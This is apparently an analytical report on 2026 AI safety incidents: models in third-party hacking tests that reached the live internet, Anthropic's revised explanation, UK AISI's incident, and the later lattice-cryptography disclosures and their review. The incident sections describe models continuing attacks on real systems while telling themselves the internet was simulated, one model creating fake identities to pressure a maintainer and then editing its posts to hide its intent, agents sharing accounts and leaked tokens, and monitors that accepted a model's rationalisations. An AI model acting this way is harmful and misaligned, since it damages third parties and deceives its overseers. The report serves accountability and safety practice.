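Irregular says accidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. This explains why a break-in was hard to spot, but not why nobody noticed the open connection, which a simple test would have revealed. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt called preventing internet access a matter of "basic control measures". Ciaran Martin told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson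 that many people in cybersecurity would think the safeguards sloppy, and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts before METR's planned outside review began. The missed transcripts included the January accident, which was another break-in.

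Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known accidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but one of the developer's own models did most of the reading, as in the Hugging Face inquiry.

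### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the accidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it argued that they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Much of the evidence came from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its program would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

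Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, listed two faults in the models alongside the lapse in security. By 9 September, Anthropic was mainly discussing these faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

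Anthropic had changed its mind after running experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but went on attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without showing them the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

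The research model's results were also worse than Anthropic had suggested in July, when it cited the fact that the model had stopped as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran parts of that attack, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

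The remedy depends on the explanation. If the open connection was the whole problem, Irregular can close it and the developer can leave the model alone. If the model's reasoning contributed, the same model might do damage in another setting where it has internet access and a hard task. In a simulated exercise based on the accidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

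A developer investigating its own accident has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame its product, and a contractor has a similar reason to protect its customers' products, even if doing so hurts it somewhat. Irregular wrote that the accident with the matching name revealed nothing particularly notable about the behaviour of any specific model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later judgement that Opus 4.7 had been reckless in the same scenario. OpenAI and Google also explained their accidents by saying that the model had mistaken a real site for part of the test. That may be true, but Anthropic had to withdraw a similar claim after examining its models more closely.

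Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering explanation and the full PyPI transcript. Even so, it chose which evidence to edit and which experiments to report. It also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, as Anthropic's staff had in July.

### The accident at UK AISI

AISI, a tester with no commercial ties to the developers, also had an accident the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

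In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible.

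This failure was technically different. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected Irregular's tests to be sealed off from the internet, and the models' instructions said they were. AISI deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but gave them no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

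AISI did much better at noticing the problem. On 28 July its security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, and the activity had already lasted three days. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, a day before it told the public. AISI released a technical report and, as Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes, some of the prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their accidents.

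### Vetting testers for safe conduct

Both testers were experts in measuring how well models hack, so they would probably have passed a check of their technical competence. Whoever vets a tester also needs to examine how it contains a model, preferably by trying to escape the test environment before testing begins. They should also consider the deadline, because a tester with 48 hours to complete thousands of runs has little time to read logs or check that nobody has registered a fictional company's name since the last test.

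Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape the environment, under close human supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Instructions should contain a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim that the model has no internet access, which may be false.

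These practices address most of what went wrong in the tests. Anthropic admits that it had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and that its earlier security work had missed outside evaluations "above all". But the practices set no deadline for reporting an accident and don't provide for inspecting the tester. If they apply to government bodies, they also give a developer more say over how those bodies test its models.

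Reporting needs its own rules because a contractor may leave disclosure to its customers. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, and that it timed its August statement to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment by then. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Google said its case didn't warrant disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. The public therefore waited about seven weeks to learn of Google's case, and learned of it from a newspaper.

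There is little on record about whether developers told governments. Google said it had notified authorities but apparently did not say which ones, and Anthropic's July post mentions notices to Irregular, the victims and PyPI but not to any government. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an accident. A contract could require the tester to look for accidents continuously and to inform the victims and a named public body within days, whether or not the customer wants publicity.

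Irregular's position also shows the danger of developers relying on a few testers and testers relying on a few customers. One flawed test environment affected models from four of the largest developers, which are also the customers Irregular most needs to keep. Anyone vetting a tester should ask how much of its income comes from the developer whose model it will test, a figure Irregular hasn't published.

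METR is becoming similarly hard to avoid as an investigator. It helped examine the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four accidents, and is discussing a review with UK AISI, with which it already works. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and usually gets free use of the models but no fee, as it did at OpenAI. METR also runs risky tests itself. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. It also disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models.

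The agreement with Anthropic gives METR more freedom than it had at OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the accidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The work was to last eight weeks at first, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR considered necessary. In July, Anthropic had also proposed letting METR run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR considers running the models and access to training data important for finding the cause of such behaviour.

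METR doesn't appear to have published any findings about the accidents yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the accident investigation. In the November report, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Anthropic's summary of the accident agreement doesn't mention who may redact the accident report.

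## The lattice papers and the Cryptography Incident Review Group

METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to its transcripts, but in November 2026 a group of cryptographers received the company's newest code-breaking results in a Slack message. The results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards that companies and governments have begun to adopt. Anthropic published them two weeks later, and the newly formed, 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released an assessment that evening. It concluded that the main attack was far too slow to threaten either standard. That conclusion is very probably right, but CIRG has told the public little about who checked the results or how it chose its members.

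### Lattices with and without structure

A lattice, the kind of regular grid that HAWK disguises, can be described by a few basic steps from the origin. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) uses the steps [3, 2] and [1, 4] as an example. Adding and subtracting copies of these steps can reach every point in that lattice. Subtracting the first from the second gives [−2, 2], which is shorter than both. A person can find the shortest step in two dimensions by drawing the grid, but nobody knows a practical method for hundreds of dimensions when the starting steps are badly chosen, even for a quantum computer.

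The two standards, which NIST published in 2024, depend on this difficulty. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use a puzzle called learning with errors to hide secrets. The owner of a key picks a secret list of small numbers, multiplies them by public numbers and adds up the results to get a series of totals. Before publishing the totals, the owner adds a small random error to each. The errors prevent anyone from recovering the secret with school algebra, and the best known attacks instead turn the puzzle into a search for short vectors in a lattice. Wen and Zheng (2026) describe the version used in the standards, module learning with errors, as the fundamental assumption underlying both.

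In an unstructured scheme, the public multipliers are independent random numbers, so a 512-by-512 table contains 262,144 of them. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses a table of the same size but builds it from four square blocks. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps round. One row of 256 numbers therefore determines a whole block, and 1,024 numbers determine the table. This structure makes keys much smaller and calculations much faster, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit, as Anthropic's model had done with HAWK.

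### Why a faster attack can be useless

Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. In the notation of CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), n is the size of each block and k, the rank, is the number of blocks along each side. If k stays fixed, the algorithm takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, where O(log n) means a constant multiple of log n. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

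An attack of this kind can be a theoretical breakthrough and still be useless in practice. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n) steps.

| Block size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^2,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,458 | 2^3,380 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,915 | 2^3,920 |

The new attack is faster than the old one only at the largest size, where nobody could ever run either attack. It is slower at smaller sizes because of a multiplier of 20 in the exponent, which big-O notation omits. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic, and Anthropic used the word in its paper's title.

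The real standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256. CIRG's fuller formula has k in the exponent, so the new attack gets slower at those levels too. The group estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the same figure as a number of qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory, and added that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG counted operations and gave no figure for memory, but on either measure nobody will run the attack in its present form.

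Anthropic still thought the result mattered for the long term. In its announcement, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest methods available but said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Links between problems can be reassuring because, if a fast attack on a cipher would also solve a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades without success, the cipher is probably safe from fast attacks.

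### Two weeks of partial secrecy

The first outside readers were about 20 experts preparing for a two-day workshop on lattices at MIT. An Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation posted the 283-page main paper in the workshop's Slack channel and told the participants to share it only with close collaborators. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* dates this message to 15 November, the night before the workshop, while CIRG gives 16 November. The participants read the paper overnight, and it became the main subject of the workshop.

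On 20 November Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist at the University of Michigan who is now a CIRG member, published an article asking AI developers to share more with academic cryptographers. Rumours were spreading by the following week. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on Friday 27 November that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result. He said it wouldn't put systems in use in imminent danger, but that he had also heard rumours of breaks that would be dangerous if real. The post appears in Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a post dated 25 November in which Aaronson was virtually certain that the labs were holding back "bombshells", so he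 may have written twice.

CIRG's website went up that weekend with a list of members and a placeholder for a "forthcoming statement". At about 3:30 on Sunday morning, 29 November, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to it on X with only the group's name. The Block reported that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis explained later that day that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to announce anything. But he had set a record in September by factoring an 896-bit RSA number with Claude's help, and a rumour was now spreading that an AI company had broken RSA, the older method that protects much of the internet. Replying to one such claim, Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people.

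The secret also leaked in a more technical way. Charles Hoskinson, a blockchain entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title on Sunday. A hash hides a long document well but a title poorly, because anyone can hash likely titles until one matches. Hoskinson had not mixed in any random text to prevent this, and by 7:10 on Monday morning the title was public. NPR then reported the main finding after speaking to three researchers who had reviewed it and asked not to be named. Anthropic released the papers at about six that evening, and CIRG's statement followed.

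Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says Anthropic had planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, then postponed to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday. His account became public through Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on another site. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a CIRG member at Cornell, independently told CNN that Anthropic's timeline "kept shifting" and that the company was rather casual about it. His statement makes the postponements quite likely but doesn't confirm the dates. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

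The delay hurt people who had nothing to do with the paper. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that many people had lost two nights' sleep and spent money on consultants and contingency plans. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, thought a result like this had never needed secrecy, and with hindsight that is true of this attack. But in mid-November, experts needed at least a night to work out whether they were looking at an emergency, and Anthropic says it tested whether the attack could be extended to deployed systems. Some delay for that seems reasonable. The last weekend is harder to defend, because several reviewers knew that the paper had nothing to do with RSA and none felt free to say so.

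Stephens-Davidowitz said it wasn't the reviewers' news to share. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who also had an advance copy, broke the silence on Monday by announcing that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why this had been left to "random folks like me". Drake blamed the leaks on there being too many reviewers and on their use of Slack instead of an encrypted messaging service. A smaller group might have leaked less, but it still couldn't have corrected a false rumour without permission. The terms of advance access could permit reviewers to say which systems a finding doesn't affect, unless doing so would point attackers to the systems it does affect.

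CIRG, which advises others on disclosing a break, also added to the confusion by launching with a placeholder during a panic. One member told CNN that this was "kind of dumb", but that the group wanted to be ready because the paper could have appeared at any moment. James Lyne, who runs the SANS Institute, a security training and research company, suspects that people also mixed up the lattice paper with separate weaknesses that AI companies had reported privately to governments.

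### What CIRG endorsed

CIRG describes the quantum algorithm as Anthropic's "most prominent claim" and calls it "the reported attack". It does not say that any member has verified the proof. Its careful wording is weaker than many headlines suggested.

The group also reports Anthropic's statement that it found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG calls the findings "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems will withstand quantum computers. Part of this evidence consists of theorems that anyone can check. The rest is a failed search, and its value depends on how hard Anthropic looked, but CIRG gives no figure for the effort. An hour of a model's work on unstructured lattices would be very weak evidence, while thousands of attempts by the model that broke HAWK would be worth something.

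CIRG found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. It expects someone to improve the attack soon and leaves open whether improvements will make ML-KEM, ML-DSA or other practical structured systems any easier to break. In a footnote, CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. It says only that these attacks are separate from Anthropic's result and slightly faster than exponential. CIRG's statement therefore can't be taken as a general assurance that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are secure.

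CIRG's recommendations go further than the finding strictly requires. It wants organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer far smaller than the new attack needs could break the systems they use now. It also wants them to choose the highest security level their applications can support, combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and similar bodies prioritise standardising more varied methods, even if these are less efficient. It asks AI developers to work with cryptographers and share their findings, including what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

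Other experts agreed about the current risk. MeriTalk reports that researchers at Cloudflare found on 1 December that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advised organisations to continue the transition. Experts differ more about the future risk. Drake invited other blockchains to abandon plans for lattice-based signatures in favour of hash-based ones, as Bitcoin and Ethereum intend to do. Aaronson told NPR he worried that the findings pointed to a vulnerability that technology would eventually exploit, given how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. CIRG's statement, which has "initial" in its title, doesn't settle that disagreement.

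### Who the reviewers were

The statement has no named authors. CIRG lists its members on its home page, and IT之家's *松口气* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reproduces the list with affiliations. The group includes Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger and Daniele Micciancio of the University of California San Diego, Phong Nguyen of the French institute Inria, and Matthew Green, who had assessed the HAWK and AES results in July. Many of the 21 members have spent their careers on lattices or code-breaking, so the group's competence is not in serious doubt.

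How these people became members is much less clear. CIRG's statement doesn't identify who founded the group. CNN reports that people who attended the MIT workshop formed it to respond to Anthropic's paper. Drake credits two members, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL, with starting an effort to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics. Both accounts could be true. NPR found that many workshop participants were members, so the most likely explanation is that they signed up and brought in colleagues. However, CIRG has not published a selection procedure.

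*Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes the group's website as it was on the day of Weis's post. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the site gives their employers only for identification. Otto found nothing about how the group picks incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The site invites interested researchers to get in touch, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. Neither CIRG's statement nor press descriptions of the site mention funding, payments to members or rules on conflicts of interest. Drake says the organisers hope to turn the group into an independent nonprofit, which would presumably need such rules.

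CIRG wrote that Anthropic had shared the results with "several of us" on 16 November, but didn't name them. Aayush Jain of Carnegie Mellon University described the Slack message to CNN in detail, and Stephens-Davidowitz spoke of waiting for Anthropic to publish, so both evidently knew of the paper early. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* notes that Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT hosted the workshop, so he almost certainly knew early too. No public record shows when the other 18 first saw the results. Peikert's article appeared a few days after the message, but readers can't tell whether he had read the paper by the time he wrote the article.

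Anthropic made this harder to see by announcing that it had shared drafts with "a group of outside cryptographers" and then linking to "the group's statement", as if all the members had received the drafts. News reports described a panel of 21 independent cryptographers that had assessed the attack. Five people may have studied the paper for two weeks and the other sixteen may have endorsed it because they trusted them. That would still be a respectable review, but by five people rather than 21. The National Academies list authors, reviewers and advisers separately. CIRG could remove the doubt in a few lines by similarly naming who read each paper, who estimated the cost and who only approved the text.

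### Anthropic's choice of readers

Anthropic decided who would see the results before the public, which is a reason to suspect that it picked friendly reviewers, but the way it shared the results makes this less likely. It sent the paper to a workshop organised by others, whose participants included some of the people best able to find a mistake in it. It evidently didn't interview them or set them a question, and their statement includes advice to AI developers that Anthropic had not followed. Kobeissi and the US government, as well as CIRG, had copies.

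But Anthropic still chose the material and the date. Drake says the package sent to the workshop contained roughly 26 results. Anthropic published four papers, which it called the most impactful. One paper can contain several results, so the two figures don't show how much Anthropic left out. CIRG links to the published collection and doesn't say whether its members saw anything else. The reviewers also couldn't tell from the package what the model had found in other parts of cryptography. Readers who applied CIRG's reassurance about lattices to encryption in general were extending it to something the group had not examined.

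### Company ties and a stake in the standards

Several members work for companies or advise them. a16z crypto's *Justin Thaler* confirms that Thaler, formerly a full-time professor at Georgetown University, joined the venture capital firm's cryptocurrency research arm in 2022. The Block reports that Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain project, but Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* places him at the Algorand Foundation. Vadim Lyubashevsky works at IBM Research. IT之家 also lists Jonathan Rouach of QEDIT, a privacy technology company, and links Vaikuntanathan to Duality Technologies.

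These ties give some members a reason to want to avoid a panic about encryption, which can lower the price of a cryptocurrency within hours. Duality sells software for computing on data while it stays encrypted, and the practical methods for doing so rely on structured lattices. There is no public evidence that Anthropic paid any member, but CIRG hasn't said that none were paid. NPR, by contrast, disclosed in its own report that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

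Some members also helped create the mathematics under attack. Lyubashevsky was one of the designers of Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2010 he, Peikert and Oded Regev introduced the structured form of learning with errors from which the module version developed. Peikert later helped design FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that competed with Kyber. The two men therefore have conflicting professional stakes, because evidence against the security of structured lattices would damage the reputation of Lyubashevsky's schemes and might help Peikert's.

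Excluding them would have left the review without people who know these schemes better than almost anyone. CIRG's finding that the standards are safe for now suits Lyubashevsky's interests, so his support for it carries less weight than the HAWK designers' acceptance of the attack on their own scheme. His support for standardising alternatives to his own schemes would carry more weight, if he personally backed that recommendation. Agreement from Cloudflare and the British agency also strengthens the finding because neither designed the schemes, although Cloudflare uses Anthropic's models. A short declaration of interests would have let readers weigh these endorsements without researching the members' careers.

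### What the machine-checked proofs settle

Anthropic released computer-checkable proofs along with the papers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that they cover the main claims and use Lean 4, the current version of the proof language. A reader who distrusts both Anthropic and CIRG can therefore have a computer check every step of the argument. This helps greatly with a 283-page paper, where a human reader could easily miss a gap, and verifying the theorem doesn't depend on which cryptographers Anthropic invited to read it.

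As Green pointed out in July, an expert still has to judge whether the theorem in the code is the one that matters. For example, the code could define a quantum algorithm's running time in a way that omits a slow step. According to Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026), AI also helped write the lattice proofs, so someone who hasn't worked on them should read the definitions closely. That is a much smaller job than checking the whole paper, and several people could do it separately.

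The proofs give even less help with the claim that mattered most to banks and governments, which concerned whether anyone could attack ML-KEM. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. A theorem about how the required computation grows doesn't determine the hidden multipliers, which decide whether the attack is feasible. CIRG estimated the total computation separately, with help from AI models that it doesn't name, and gave the result in a footnote without the calculation. No one can test the estimate by running the attack, as they could with HAWK. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at Trail of Bits, similarly said in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that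 such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet.

CIRG's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 2^800 for the standard to be in danger, because ML-KEM's designers meant its smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. But estimates of this kind can change a lot. Drake says that Anthropic lowered its own figure from about 2^10,000 operations to 2^1,000 before publication. If so, the company quickly cut the exponent by far more than the further cut needed to threaten ML-KEM. The early reductions were probably the easy ones, and CIRG puts the true number of operations well above 2^1,000 even after its own attempts to optimise the attack. Still, a published calculation would let others look for further reductions.

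Machine-checked proof thus replaces the part of a reviewer's work where bias does the least harm, since a false step in a proof is false whoever points it out. Reviewers must still estimate costs, judge how likely improvements are and advise people on what to do, and their interests can affect all of this. Who the reviewers are therefore matters just as much when a developer publishes verified proofs.

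### Peikert's case for access and failed attacks

In an article published in The Index on 20 November, Peikert proposed ways to make outsiders less dependent on invitations. He asked AI developers to publish the attacks that failed and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them properly. According to Coin Insider, he argued that uncertainty about how AI performs against widely used cryptography "does real damage", because it makes it harder to decide which schemes to trust and could lead people to abandon sound ones needlessly. The rumours of the following week supported his argument.

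Access to the model would let outside researchers choose what to test. With Anthropic's papers, they could judge only the targets that the company and its model had chosen. A lattice specialist with the same model could direct it at ML-KEM with n fixed at 256, or spend a month trying to reduce the computation the new attack needs. Vaikuntanathan similarly told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more. The HAWK and AES attacks each cost roughly $100,000 in computing, which few university groups could afford, so a developer would probably have to donate the computing and could then decide who deserved it. Peikert and his colleagues would benefit from such donations, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

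CIRG's statement adopted almost all of the request about failed attacks but did not repeat the call for access to models. The group hasn't explained the omission. Records of failures would be useful because cryptographers trust a cipher partly for the attacks it has survived. If a developer reported that a model had spent 10,000 hours on ML-KEM and made no progress, users would have some evidence of its security. The report would need to describe the model, the instructions and the approaches tried, since the model's early runs on AES had failed too. It would also go out of date quickly as models improved.

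Publishing failures also makes it harder for a developer to keep a dangerous finding secret. If it has reported failed attacks on nine widely used systems and says nothing about the tenth, attackers will know where to look.

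## Encryption weaknesses reported to governments but not published

Two days after Anthropic published the lattice papers, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported other weaknesses, in encryption already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that they had found such weaknesses, but neither has published them or explained how it found them. Governments have therefore reviewed the findings, and no cryptographer outside the companies and governments has publicly claimed to have checked them.

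### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In a joint statement only a few paragraphs long, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed. They are in the underlying mathematics, so they are harder to repair than the flaw in OpenBSD, which came from a missing check in the code. Every program that uses an affected method has the same problem, even if its code is correct, and its users must choose larger keys or switch to another method.

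The companies didn't name the affected methods, but their advice suggests that the weaknesses are probably in RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography or something closely related. They want organisations to move to the post-quantum standards, which they say use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. As Knodel explains, those standards replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods. They don't replace AES, so moving to them wouldn't repair a weakness there. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes the unproven assumption behind public-key encryption, that some calculations are much easier to do than to undo. Most people can multiply 89 by 97 on paper in under a minute but need longer to find the two numbers whose product is 8,633. When the product has 617 digits, as it commonly does in RSA, nobody has published a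 practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

Weak hints point to elliptic curves. On 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used curve. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish summary of reports in the Financial Times and elsewhere, says sources saw no urgent risk to 2,048-bit RSA. But experts already expected quantum computers to break elliptic curves eventually, so Google and Mozilla had reason to move anyway.

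The two companies' statement doesn't say that they independently found the same weakness, which would be good evidence that it is real. They may have found different weaknesses, and they don't mention checking each other's work. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact timelines, so outsiders can't tell whether this took days or months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private conversations with the government to the summer. In July, Anthropic publicly asked how to handle such a flaw, as CyberScoop reported.

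The companies' plans suggest they take the weaknesses seriously. They intend to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, and to finish critical systems first. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies make exceptions, those safeguards could also block academic cryptographers such as Peikert, who want to use the strongest models for this kind of testing.

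### Two US statements on the same day

The US government had published two statements on 2 December. The NSA issued one of them on its own, for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, military command and weapons, or hold classified data. The NSA described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information and urged operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

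The NSA issued the other statement, for industry and the public, with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The three agencies had assessed the matter with the technology companies involved and concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They also expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar capabilities eventually. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't name the affected systems or set any technical requirements. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for frontier AI.

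The NSA signed both statements on the same day, so it presumably saw no contradiction, perhaps because the two sentences cover different things. In its full sentence, which appears in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the NSA calls the combination of the AI discoveries and "the existing concerns about quantum computing" significant. The joint statement's sentence is about recent AI advances alone, and it rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It could still be true if a weakness endangered a few targets now, or many in ten years.

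The two audiences also have different secrets to protect. A stolen card number is useless once the card expires, but a government may need to protect an informant's name for decades. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies, including those of the United States, store encrypted data they can't read yet, hoping to read it later. If a rival is already storing an embassy's messages, an attack that becomes practical in 2032 could expose what the embassy sends today.

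The amount of computation an attack requires matters just as much. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 10 trillion years. If a discovery cut the work to, hypothetically, 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks for each key. A government might devote that much computing to a rival's military communications, though nobody would do so for a stranger's bank account. If the discovery cut the work only to 2^100 steps, the machine would still need 40,000 years per key, and the danger would come from further improvements.

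VandeHei's account is closer to the two-week case. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He names no source for this, and the companies' statement doesn't include it. The discovery might instead reduce the size of the quantum computer an attacker would need, in which case nobody could carry out the attack until such a machine existed. The official statements are compatible with either reading.

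The NSA's technical guidance doesn't settle the question. In it, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government hasn't approved, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies, but doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them. It also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible. The NSA would hardly give its own contractors that advice if it knew of an attack that made the size of an RSA key irrelevant.

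### The British confirmation

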